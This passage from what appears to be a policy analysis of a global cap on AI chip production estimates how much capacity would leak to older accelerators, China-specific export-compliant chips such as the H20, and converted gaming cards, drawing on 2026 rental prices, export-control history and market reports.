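By late November, part of the shortage had turned into a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that the sudden excess had cast doubt on the assumption of endless demand. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The summary attributed this to new US export rules, which left more chips for American customers, along with higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres.

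Anthropic decided not to renew its lease from SpaceX on about 50,000 H200s, which are older chips. SpaceX then offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said that some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out their own chips.

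Hourly rents held up better, rising for the B200, H100 and H200 in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). 中财网 found no sign in early December that demand was drying up. The two sets of figures are compatible because five-year rents depend on how many chips people expect in 2028, while hourly rents depend on how many are available today. JPMorgan, as quoted by Parekh, estimates that AI chip shipments will grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. A renter who believed those estimates would hesitate to pay a shortage price for five years.

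### How much capacity longer lives would add

Under a cap, owners would have stronger reasons to keep old chips running. The capacity this adds depends on how many chips survive, how many would otherwise have been scrapped, and how many break. Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so the stocks below are assumed round numbers. The power figures include the server and cooling, as in the earlier cost comparison.

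| Chip | Assumed stock | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.5 million | 0.13 | 0.06 million | 280 |
| A100 | 1.5 million | 0.32 | 0.47 million | 525 |
| H100 and H200 | 4 million | 1 | 4 million | 950 |
| B200, for comparison | – | 2.27 | – | 1,515 |

On these assumptions, the surviving V100s and A100s together match the arithmetic speed of about 240,000 B200s. Most of the older capacity is in H100s and H200s.

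Chip failures limit how long the stock can last. The interruption rate in Meta's H100 run was equivalent to about 17% per chip per year, but many interruptions left the chip unharmed. Suppose that 5% of chips fail permanently each year and that owners normally retire 10% a year, including the failures. After five years, 59% of the stock would remain at the normal retirement rate. If owners kept every working chip because of a cap, 77% would remain. The difference is about 0.83 million H100-equivalents, of which V100s and A100s would supply only about 0.1 million.

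The result is sensitive to the failure rate. The gain would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents if 2% of chips failed each year, and 0.15 million if 9% did. Even the larger gain is small compared with new production. It would equal 9% of the chips JPMorgan estimates will ship in 2026, if each were only as fast as an H100.

The stock will be much larger by the time any cap begins. According to Parekh's figures from JPMorgan, makers will have shipped about 50 million AI chips between 2025 and 2027. With 5% failures and 10% normal retirement, a cap that started in 2028 would keep an extra 9 million of them in use after five years. Another 29 million would have survived without the cap, so they count as uncovered capacity but not as leakage.

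Owners usually retire old chips before they break because power and space are limited. A megawatt of B200s does nearly three times as much arithmetic as a megawatt of A100s, and it takes seven servers with eight A100s each to match one server with eight B200s. An owner who cannot get more power therefore gains a lot by replacing A100s. A cap on new chips would take away that option, so the old ones could stay in use. A100s already suit some buildings better than newer chips do, and Tom's Hardware names older infrastructure as one reason they remain profitable.

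### A shortage caused by demand and one caused by a cap

Chips were scarce in 2026 because demand grew faster than supply, even though supply grew by about 60% on JPMorgan's estimate. More people wanted computing of every kind, including some who would have rented an A100 whatever a B200 cost. A cap would reduce the supply of new chips without changing demand for computing, so only buyers who had lost access to new chips would add to demand for old ones. Ornn's 37% increase in rented A100s includes customers who would have chosen A100s anyway, so it overstates how many moved down from newer chips.

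Cloud companies would also have different expectations under a cap. In 2026 they knew that more accelerators were coming, so they had little reason to repair or refurbish old ones for the long term. Under a credible ten-year cap, they would buy spare parts, move working chips out of broken servers and sign longer leases, so more old chips would stay in use than in 2026. A cap would also free the power that new accelerators would have used, whereas in 2026 old and new chips had to share it.

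AI users barely felt the 2026 shortage. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down while chip rents rose, as Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Usage surged, and AI companies absorbed the higher rents. Under a cap, they could not do that indefinitely. Once they raised prices, some customers would use less AI, which would remove some of the demand that might have gone to old chips.

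## Export-control evidence: China's purchases of A800, H800 and H20 chips

The US government made leading-edge AI chips scarce in China by restricting their sale from October 2022, and it has changed the limit several times since. Each change is a natural experiment that shows how buyers respond to a limit they don't control. Nvidia designed chips to fit just under the first two limits, and Chinese companies bought about 1.7 million of them.

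Nvidia does not publish sales by model. Most of the unit figures below come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies mainly on Epoch AI's data. The dollar figures are the unit figures multiplied by Epoch AI's price ranges, except in the H200 row, where the number of chips is derived from Nvidia's reported revenue.

| Period | Chip | Units sold to China | Sales | H100-equivalents |
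|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | $2.0–3.0 billion | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | $1.2–1.8 billion | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | $2.9–4.1 billion | 116,000 |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | $15–21 billion | 224,000 |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | H200 | 80,000–109,000 | $2.4 billion | 80,000–109,000 |

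The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, but sold the A800, H800 and H20 only in China. ChinaTalk estimates that China's legal purchases before the H200 totaled 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents (90% range), including a few AMD chips.

### October 2022: a limit on fast chips with fast links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule. It covered chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The A100 narrowly met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

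Since the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia needed to change only one. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and kept the same memory and the same speed for the arithmetic that AI uses. Epoch AI dates the first shipments of the A800, the A100 with slower links, to the same month as the rule. The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, came out by the end of that year.

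DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The company reported 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which implies that DeepSeek used about 30% of the chips' 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. Its engineers had to work around the H800's slower links, so they sent each token to experts on at most four servers, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, and scheduled transfers to overlap with arithmetic.

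The H800 was therefore close to a perfect substitute for the H100 in a run of this size, with a quality discount near 1 in the timber formula. But this is weak evidence that gaming cards would substitute as well, because the rule slowed only NVLink. DeepSeek's servers communicated over a separate network at about 50 gigabytes per second per chip, or 400 per server, which is 32 times the speed of the shared 100-gigabit connection in the earlier example of a server with eight gaming cards.

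### October 2023: limits on speed and density

A year later BIS dropped the condition on link speed, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. This ended legal sales of both chips. The rule also covered the RTX 4090 gaming card.

BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and sold them as a set. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. A lower tier, with a lighter review, covered two groups of chips:

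- TPP from 2,400 to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to 5.92
- TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 to 5.92

Nvidia's response, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. SemiAnalysis described it and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, as right at the limit for both measures. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled.

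| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 990 | 990 | 148 | 990 |
| TPP | 15,840 | 15,840 | 2,368 | 15,840 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |

The H20 has 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100, but 19% more memory bandwidth and the same link speed. The export rule did not limit memory bandwidth or link speed, so Nvidia could cut arithmetic speed and keep what decode needs.

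For Llama 3 8B, the earlier decode formula gives up to 240 tokens per second on an H20 with a single user, compared with 200 on an H100. The H20's memory can hold 148 users and the H100's 119, but with 148 users the H20's arithmetic takes 16 milliseconds per step, four times as long as reading the parameters. This limits the H20 to about 4,100 tokens per second when its memory is full, compared with about 5,000 for the H100. In prefill, the H20 is 6.7 times slower than the H100. ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, which seems right for decode but too generous for long prompts.

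At around $12,000, an H20 cost about half as much as an H100. Chinese buyers paid 3.2 times as much per unit of arithmetic speed as H100 buyers elsewhere, but only 40% as much per unit of memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* reports that Nvidia had cut the price by more than 10%, to roughly 100,000 yuan, to compete with a Huawei chip that cost over 120,000. It also quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that the H20 cost more to make than the H100 because it had more memory. Nvidia accepted the thinner margin, presumably because it could not sell anything better in China.

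China bought about a million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, according to analysts' estimates that Epoch AI cites. The H20s sold by April 2025 have the combined arithmetic speed of 224,000 H100s and the combined memory bandwidth of 1.8 million H100s.

### 2025: a licence requirement, then a fee

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The controls now covered the features that had made the H20 useful. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first ten weeks of that quarter, before the change. Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue* puts H20 sales at more than $7 billion for a single quarter. That figure probably includes the $2.5 billion of orders that Nvidia said it could no longer deliver.

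In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in exchange for export licences. H20 sales hardly recovered, with Nvidia reporting about $50 million of revenue from the chip for the quarter to October, roughly 1% of what it had earned from it in the spring. By then Beijing was publicly questioning the H20's security, and Chinese companies that bought it risked displeasing their government.

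### The H200 opening of December 2025 and January 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) notes that Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from domestic subsidies.

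BIS's January rule allowed case-by-case licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. It was the first of these published limits to include memory bandwidth, though the threshold was well above the H200's bandwidth. The rule also capped sales of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, roughly twice its forecast for Chinese production in 2026. The chips had to be tested in an American laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which let the US government collect its 25% as an import tariff.

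By spring Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, American rules required those customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Bernstein analysts had put it at 66% in 2024.

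Nvidia began shipping H200 chips to China in the summer (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips there in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). China accounted for about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter, down from about 19% while the A800 and H800 were legal.

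### Beijing's limit on Nvidia purchases

The small number of H200 sales is a poor guide to how many of the chips Chinese companies wanted. In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when "necessary", according to CNAS. The government published no formal ban, so it could tighten or loosen the restriction at any time.

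In July, Chinese officials reportedly offered Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek permission to buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and asked them to use Chinese processors for inference where they could (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026, a Reuters report). Calculations based on the hardware would suggest the same split.

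Two people cited in the same report said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $22,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $13 billion, more than five times the revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales, or the sources may be wrong.

Prices suggest strong demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a new workstation card that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

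*传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Chinese orders for the card totalled more than 6 million, although Nvidia expects to make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia told partners that it might supply only 5–10% of the cards ordered. Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of an order have a reason to order more than they need, so the 6 million probably overstates demand. Even so, the orders show that large companies will turn to workstation cards when they cannot get accelerators. If a cap exempted such cards, similar orders could come from many countries at once.

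### How much the H20 replaced

Actual sales of the H20 can be used to estimate a leakage rate. Suppose that without the October 2023 rule, China had kept its 19% share of Nvidia's sales. In the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about $102 billion from computing hardware, so China would have spent about $19 billion. That would have bought about 690,000 H800s at Epoch AI's average 2024 price for an H100.

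| | 690,000 H800s (lost) | 1 million H20s (bought) | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, in H100-equivalents | 690,000 | 150,000 | 22% |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s' worth | 690,000 | 1.2 million | 173% |

The rule thus removed nearly four-fifths of the arithmetic speed China would have bought from Nvidia, but China ended up with more memory bandwidth than it otherwise would have. The 22% nearly matches the middle case of the timber formula, partly by luck, since some of that case's inputs were invented.

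This estimate assumes that Nvidia could have made 690,000 more H800s during a worldwide shortage, and that China's share would not have changed for other reasons. If China's share had fallen to 15% anyway, the H20s would have replaced 28% of the lost arithmetic speed. The estimate also leaves out Chinese-made chips and chips that reached China illegally.

Growing demand for AI also complicates the evidence, because Chinese companies would have bought more chips in 2024 under any rule. Measured in H100-equivalents per year, their legal purchases were about 24% higher in the H20 period than in the A800 and H800 period, while Nvidia's worldwide revenue from computing hardware grew 2.6-fold over roughly the same time. The October 2023 limit therefore held back China's training capacity even though Chinese companies bought far more chips.

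Some purchases were probably stockpiling. In August 2023, two months before BIS ended sales of the A800, the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $4 billion of it for delivery in 2024. The evidence of stockpiling is weaker for early 2025. The analyst Claus Aasholm estimated that H20 sales were growing 50% a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China*. At that rate, about $5 billion of the $12 billion for 2024 would have come in the last quarter. The next quarter's $7.1 billion, including undelivered orders, would be about 40% higher, so existing growth could explain it without a last-minute rush.

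Under a global cap, buyers would have equally good reasons to stockpile. Governments would probably negotiate in public for months or years, and companies could use that time to add to the existing stock.

### Redesign by the seller

Buyers had something to switch to because Nvidia designed three China-only chips, the A800, H800 and H20, in response to export controls. The A800 appeared within weeks of the rules that prompted it, and the H20 within four months. Nvidia could move quickly because it was disabling parts of chips that TSMC already knew how to make, so it did not have to wait years for new factories.

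A production cap that defined capped chips by TPP would encourage the same substitution worldwide. If the cap stopped TSMC from making H100s, TSMC could use the same wafers to make H20s. Each die would be 85% slower at arithmetic, but with enough HBM the world's decode capacity would hardly fall. The April 2025 requirement closed this gap for exports to China by including memory bandwidth. A limit on wafers or on the number of large dies would also close it, since an H20 uses as much silicon as an H100.

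Nvidia might have less reason to design chips that avoid the limits under a global cap than under export controls. It made the H20 because it could not sell H100s in China. Under a cap, it could sell its full quota of capped chips at a much higher price, and cheap H20s might take some of those sales. But buyers would still pay for extra inference capacity, and if Nvidia didn't supply it, a rival could.

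### A limit in one country and a cap everywhere

Chinese companies could also respond to the rules by getting the restricted chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's median estimate is lower, at 452,000. Chinese companies could also rent an estimated 1 million or so H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, though the figure could be between 600,000 and 1.8 million. By these estimates, renting alone gave China more than twice as much computing capacity as all its legal purchases.

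A global cap would shrink both sources. Smugglers could move chips between countries but could not add to the world's total unless someone ran a secret factory. A company that rented capped chips abroad would have to outbid other customers for the same limited supply. Buyers would therefore depend more on weak substitutes than Chinese companies did, and might look for them harder than the H20's sales suggest.

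China's purchases don't show how far the supply of substitute chips would stretch if many countries wanted them at once. China was one customer among many, and Nvidia could make 1.5 million H20s for it without running short of factory capacity. If the United States, Europe and the Gulf states all wanted the same substitute, they would find less to buy and would bid up its price much faster.

The US government has since restricted the chips that Chinese companies can rent. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required licences for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing capacity to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted.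 If the rule works, Chinese companies will lose access to many leading-edge chips while Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s and can fill only a fraction of their orders for workstation cards. Their purchases in 2027 would then be a closer test of a global cap than anything since 2022.

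## Consumer-market evidence: gaming cards and 48GB conversions

Chinese companies that could not get enough accelerators have also bought gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, an October 2026 summary of a Financial Times report, puts their purchases at more than 1 million gaming and workstation cards. A million RTX 5090s would have the arithmetic speed of about 212,000 H100s, nearly matching the 1.5 million H20s Nvidia sold in China up to April 2025. The comparison is rough because the purchases included other models.

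### What a gaming card has and what it lacks

A graphics card computes the colours of millions of pixels at once, so its processor has thousands of small arithmetic units running in parallel. Nvidia's gaming cards also have the matrix-multiplication circuits found in its accelerators. Both run the same programming software, so a developer can write a program on an RTX 4090 and move it to an H100 with few changes.

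For AI work, the main weaknesses of gaming cards are their small memories, their lack of HBM and the slow links between them.

Cooling is also a problem when gaming cards are used in servers. Gaming cards have large fans that blow hot air around inside the case, and some models are so thick that they take up four expansion slots. A server needs thin cards that push the heat straight out of the back.

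The licence for Nvidia's gaming driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, has also prohibited use in data centres since 2017, as Amir (2026) notes in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*. The licence doesn't stop the card from working there, but it probably deters a large American cloud company, which depends on Nvidia for its accelerators, more than it deters a small firm in Shenzhen.

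### China after October 2023

The October 2023 export rule covered the RTX 4090 because it counts the card's speed with 16-bit accumulation, 330 trillion FLOP/s, which is twice the card's peak for training. That gives a TPP of 330 × 16 = 5,280, above the limit of 4,800, so Nvidia had to cut the card's speed by only about 9%. In December it released the RTX 4090D for China, with fewer cores and lower power consumption, according to TechSpot.

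Meanwhile, workshops were turning the original RTX 4090 into server hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes workers removing the processor and memory from gaming cards and mounting them on a smaller board with a blower, a single fan that drives air out of the back. The rebuilt card took up two slots, so four or more fitted in one machine. The workshops sold the leftover boards and coolers, sometimes for less than $50.

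The factory in that article had reportedly received its cards before the ban, so repackaging them added no arithmetic capacity. The shortage still spread to older products. The price of the RTX 4090 rose to more than $2,700 in China, and the previous generation's RTX 3090 went up 40% to $986.

By late June 2024 workshops were also doubling the cards' memory. They moved the processor to a new board that held twice as many memory chips, so an RTX 4090D had 48 gigabytes. The converted card cost about $2,500, compared with an official price of $1,815 for the 24-gigabyte version. Nvidia's workstation card with 48 gigabytes cost about $7,000, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*.

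Converted cards also appeared for rent on AutoDL, a Chinese cloud service. TechSpot gives a price of 3 cents an hour for an RTX 4080 Super rebuilt with 32 gigabytes of memory. That would barely cover the electricity, so it was probably a promotional rate or a mistake.

### What the extra memory does

A conversion doesn't change the card's arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, so a 48-gigabyte card counts the same in H100-equivalents as an unconverted one. But it can do much more inference. The table applies the earlier decode formula to Llama 3 8B at 16-bit precision, with as many users as each card's memory can hold.

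| Card | Users | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | Cards per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 24GB | 14 | 600 | 42 | 8.3 |
| RTX 4090, 48GB | 59 | 1,240 | 21 | 4.0 |
| RTX 5090, 32GB | 29 | 1,640 | 56 | 3.0 |

With 48 gigabytes of memory, the RTX 4090 can serve four times as many users each time it reads the parameters, which doubles its output. Each user gets half as many tokens per second, but 21 tokens per second is still faster than most people read. For a buyer in 2024, twice the output for 38% more money was a good deal. If an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour, the conversion raises the hourly rent at which the card can compete from 28 cents to 59 cents.

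The conversion also lets some larger models fit on one card. A model with 70 billion parameters, for example, takes up 35 gigabytes at 4-bit precision, which is too much for an RTX 4090 or 5090 as sold. The conversion helps less with pretraining because it doesn't speed up the slow links.

Workshops can also reuse memory from old cards. Tom's Hardware describes a technician who took the extra chips from broken cards. In 2026, as memory prices rose, sellers offered the RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 gaming card, rebuilt with 22 gigabytes of memory for about $500. Notebookcheck reports that the memory in these rebuilt cards came from dead cards and retired cryptocurrency-mining cards. A new RTX 5060 Ti with 16 gigabytes cost around $570, according to TechSpot.

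### Prices in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, a liquid-cooled RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes of memory sold for $3,400 in China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400*. By April 2025, 48-gigabyte RTX 4090Ds cost 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (roughly $2,700 to $5,500). Dealers outside China now sell 48-gigabyte cards too. Viperatech, for example, lists a *Peladn Geforce Rtx 4090 48GB Turbo*.

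An ordinary 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 was listed at $3,840 in May 2026. If a conversion still added 38%, the 48-gigabyte version would cost about $5,300, and perhaps more because memory has become expensive. The earlier cost comparison assumed a price of $3,000 for the RTX 4090. At $3,840, 10<sup>18</sup> useful training operations on the card cost $1.17, which is 13% more than in that comparison.

Workshops have tried the same conversion on the RTX 5090. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted* reports a 128-gigabyte version for $13,200. This single sighting doesn't establish that anyone makes these cards in quantity, since an earlier 96-gigabyte RTX 4090 turned out to be a one-off.

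The price of the standard RTX 5090 more than quadrupled between its launch and October 2026. The June and September prices below come from Tom's Hardware, and the October price comes from *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026).

| Date | RTX 5090 price | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1,999 | List price at launch |
| June 2026 | $4,299 | Median |
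| Early September 2026 | $5,199 | Lowest online |
| Mid-September 2026 | $6,500–9,500 | Independent sellers |
| 10 October 2026 | $8,045 | Lowest at Best Buy |
| Mid-November 2026 | $6,599 | Lowest at Newegg |

The RTX PRO 6000 now costs $16,000, up from $8,565 at launch, according to TweakTown (2026). In September, GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"* called the RTX 5090 a bargain by comparison, since many companies can make do with its 32 gigabytes of memory. By November, however, the RTX 5090 had become more expensive per gigabyte, at $206 against $167 for the RTX PRO 6000.

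### Idle cards in April 2025

Some of the 48-gigabyte cards on sale in April 2025 came from data centres. DigiTimes Asia, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that some Chinese operators were removing RTX 4090Ds from their racks and reselling them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* attributes the sales to overcapacity. Operators needed to use 70–75% of their capacity to make a profit but were using less than 20%. Rental income would have taken three to five years to cover the cost of a card.

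TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* suggests that some operators may instead have been making room for newer inference hardware. Either way, gaming cards stood idle in a country that was short of accelerators. Local governments had encouraged a rush of data-centre building in 2023 and 2024, and customers who wanted large, well-connected clusters had little use for the hardware at some of those sites. This is a reason to assume a fairly steep quality discount when estimating leakage.

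But people were buying the 48-gigabyte cards at well above the official price of the 24-gigabyte version. The cards may have been more useful to small firms with one machine than to a data centre trying to rent out thousands.

### How far to trust the reports

Much of this evidence is thin. The 2023 account of the workshops rests on one person's visit and photographs, posted on a Baidu forum. The two articles on overcapacity retell a single DigiTimes report and don't quite agree. TechRadar reports that sellers fit blowers to prepare cards for consumers, which makes little sense because blowers suit servers. According to Amir, AI may have generated the photographs of RTX 5090s bought "by the pallet" for AI servers in September 2026. Such reports show that a trade exists but give almost no indication of its size.

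The Financial Times, Reuters and Bloomberg reports are stronger because they draw on people inside the industry, though all of those people are anonymous. The Reuters and Bloomberg figures are also consistent. Reuters counted Chinese orders for more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500s. Two weeks later, Bloomberg put the orders at $70 billion, or about 6.4 million cards at $11,000 each, and said only about 1% would arrive over the next few months (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*). The agreement would mean less if both reporters spoke to the same people.

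Reports differ on why Chinese companies bought few of the RTX 6000D, an earlier workstation card for China, in 2025. The Standard's *Nvidias new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* attributes this to its price of around 50,000 yuan, since the banned RTX 5090 was faster and cost less than half as much on the grey market. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, says buyers were holding out for permission to buy something better. But Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) reports that several companies had planned to order tens of thousands before China's internet regulator told them to stop. The weak sales are therefore poor evidence of how well such cards replace accelerators.

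The RTX PRO 5500 orders are more informative because they show how much buyers were willing to pay. A card with a TPP below 4,800 can do at most 300 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, 30% of an H100. At about $11,400 per card, buyers were offering at least $38,000 for the computing power of one H100, which costs about $26,000 elsewhere. According to Stan, they plan to use the cards mainly for inference, where memory matters more than arithmetic.

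### How much capacity the gaming cards hold

Sales figures are not published, so this estimate assumes that Nvidia sells about a million of its top gaming card each year. At $1,500 each, that would be 13% of the roughly $11 billion that its gaming business earned in the fiscal year to January 2025, a believable share for its most expensive model. The stocks below follow from that rate and could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The third and fourth columns use 16-bit precision with a 32-bit running total.

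| Card | Assumed stock, end of 2026 | H100-equivalents per card | Total H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth, in H100s' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti | 1.5 million | 0.07 | 0.11 million | 0.42 million |
| RTX 4090 and 4090D | 2.5 million | 0.17 | 0.42 million | 0.75 million |
| RTX 5090 and 5090D | 2 million | 0.21 | 0.42 million | 1.07 million |
| Total | 6 million | – | 0.95 million | 2.24 million |

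The conversion to H100 equivalents depends heavily on the precision chosen. At 4 bits, an RTX 5090 peaks at 1,676 trillion operations per second. An H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so it can't exceed its 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion. By that measure, the RTX 5090s alone would equal 1.7 million H100s, but hardly anyone trains large models entirely at 4 bits.

Most of the 6 million cards belong to people who play games on them. We assume that a fifth are already used for AI work and that players would sell a quarter of the rest if a cap raised prices. We also assume that the cards are in use 70% of the time, because small operators cannot keep them busy constantly. For large training runs, slow links reduce utilization from 40% in an ordinary cluster to the 24% that Pluralis measured in its run on gaming and workstation cards.

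| Step | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| All high-end gaming cards | 950,000 |
| After removing cards that players keep | 380,000 |
| After idle time | 270,000 |
| After slow links, for large training runs | 160,000 |

The 160,000 total equals about 70,000 B200s. That is 1% of the AI chips JPMorgan expects to ship in 2026 if each is only as fast as an H100, and less if they are faster. Half of the 160,000 would be leakage, and the other half comes from cards that already do AI work. If the stock were twice as large and players sold half their cards, the total would be about 480,000.

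Inference on models that fit on one card does not need fast links. After the same deductions for players' cards and idle time, the remaining memory bandwidth equals that of about 630,000 H100s. Players could also rent out the cards they keep, but this would add little. If one in twenty did so for half of each day, they would add about 14,000 H100-equivalents before any loss from slow links.

Anyone trying to hide a single training run from a government, however, would find it hard to buy enough gaming cards quietly. The earlier estimate for a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was about 250,000 RTX 5090s, an eighth of the assumed stock, and the buyer would have to get them from shops and players all over the world.

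### The memory shortage and supply under a cap

In 2026 the price of the RTX 5090 rose sharply and the card became harder to find. AI data centres had made memory scarce, and Nvidia and AMD adjusted their supply of gaming cards based on demand and how much memory each model used (Wccftech, 2026). Gaming card prices rose by nearly 15% on average between November 2025 and February 2026. The RTX 5070 Ti rose 25%, and only the RTX 5090 rose more (TechSpot, 2026).

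Card makers then raised prices again. The Next Web tells of a buyer who ordered an Asus RTX 5090 for $4,429 through Nvidia's own marketplace. Asus told Nvidia that it could no longer supply the card at that price, and the order was cancelled. In October, two people known for leaking Nvidia's plans said that the company would reserve all future chips of the RTX 5090's type for workstation cards, according to Lilly. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but the incentive is plain, since a workstation card sells for more than twice as much. Later that month a laptop maker complained of "massive price increases and extremely limited supply", as quoted in TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?*

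Governments also restrict where the cards can go. In May, China added the RTX 5090D V2, a version Nvidia made for the Chinese market, to its list of banned imports, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026).

In 2026 gaming cards competed for wafers and memory with accelerators that earned Nvidia far more. Two of Reuters' sources expected much of Nvidia's TSMC capacity to go to Rubin, its next data-centre platform, from 2027. That would help explain why Nvidia can make at most 3 million RTX PRO 5500s that year. A cap on accelerators would free some of that capacity for the products that are now scarce, so Nvidia could probably make more gaming cards under a cap than it did during the 2026 shortage.

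The RTX 5090's die is about 750 square millimetres, compared with 814 for the H100's. If a cap freed enough wafers for 2 million H100 dies, TSMC could use them to make roughly 2.2 million RTX 5090 dies, ignoring differences in manufacturing losses. Those cards would provide about 460,000 H100-equivalents, or 23% of what the wafers would have provided as H100s.

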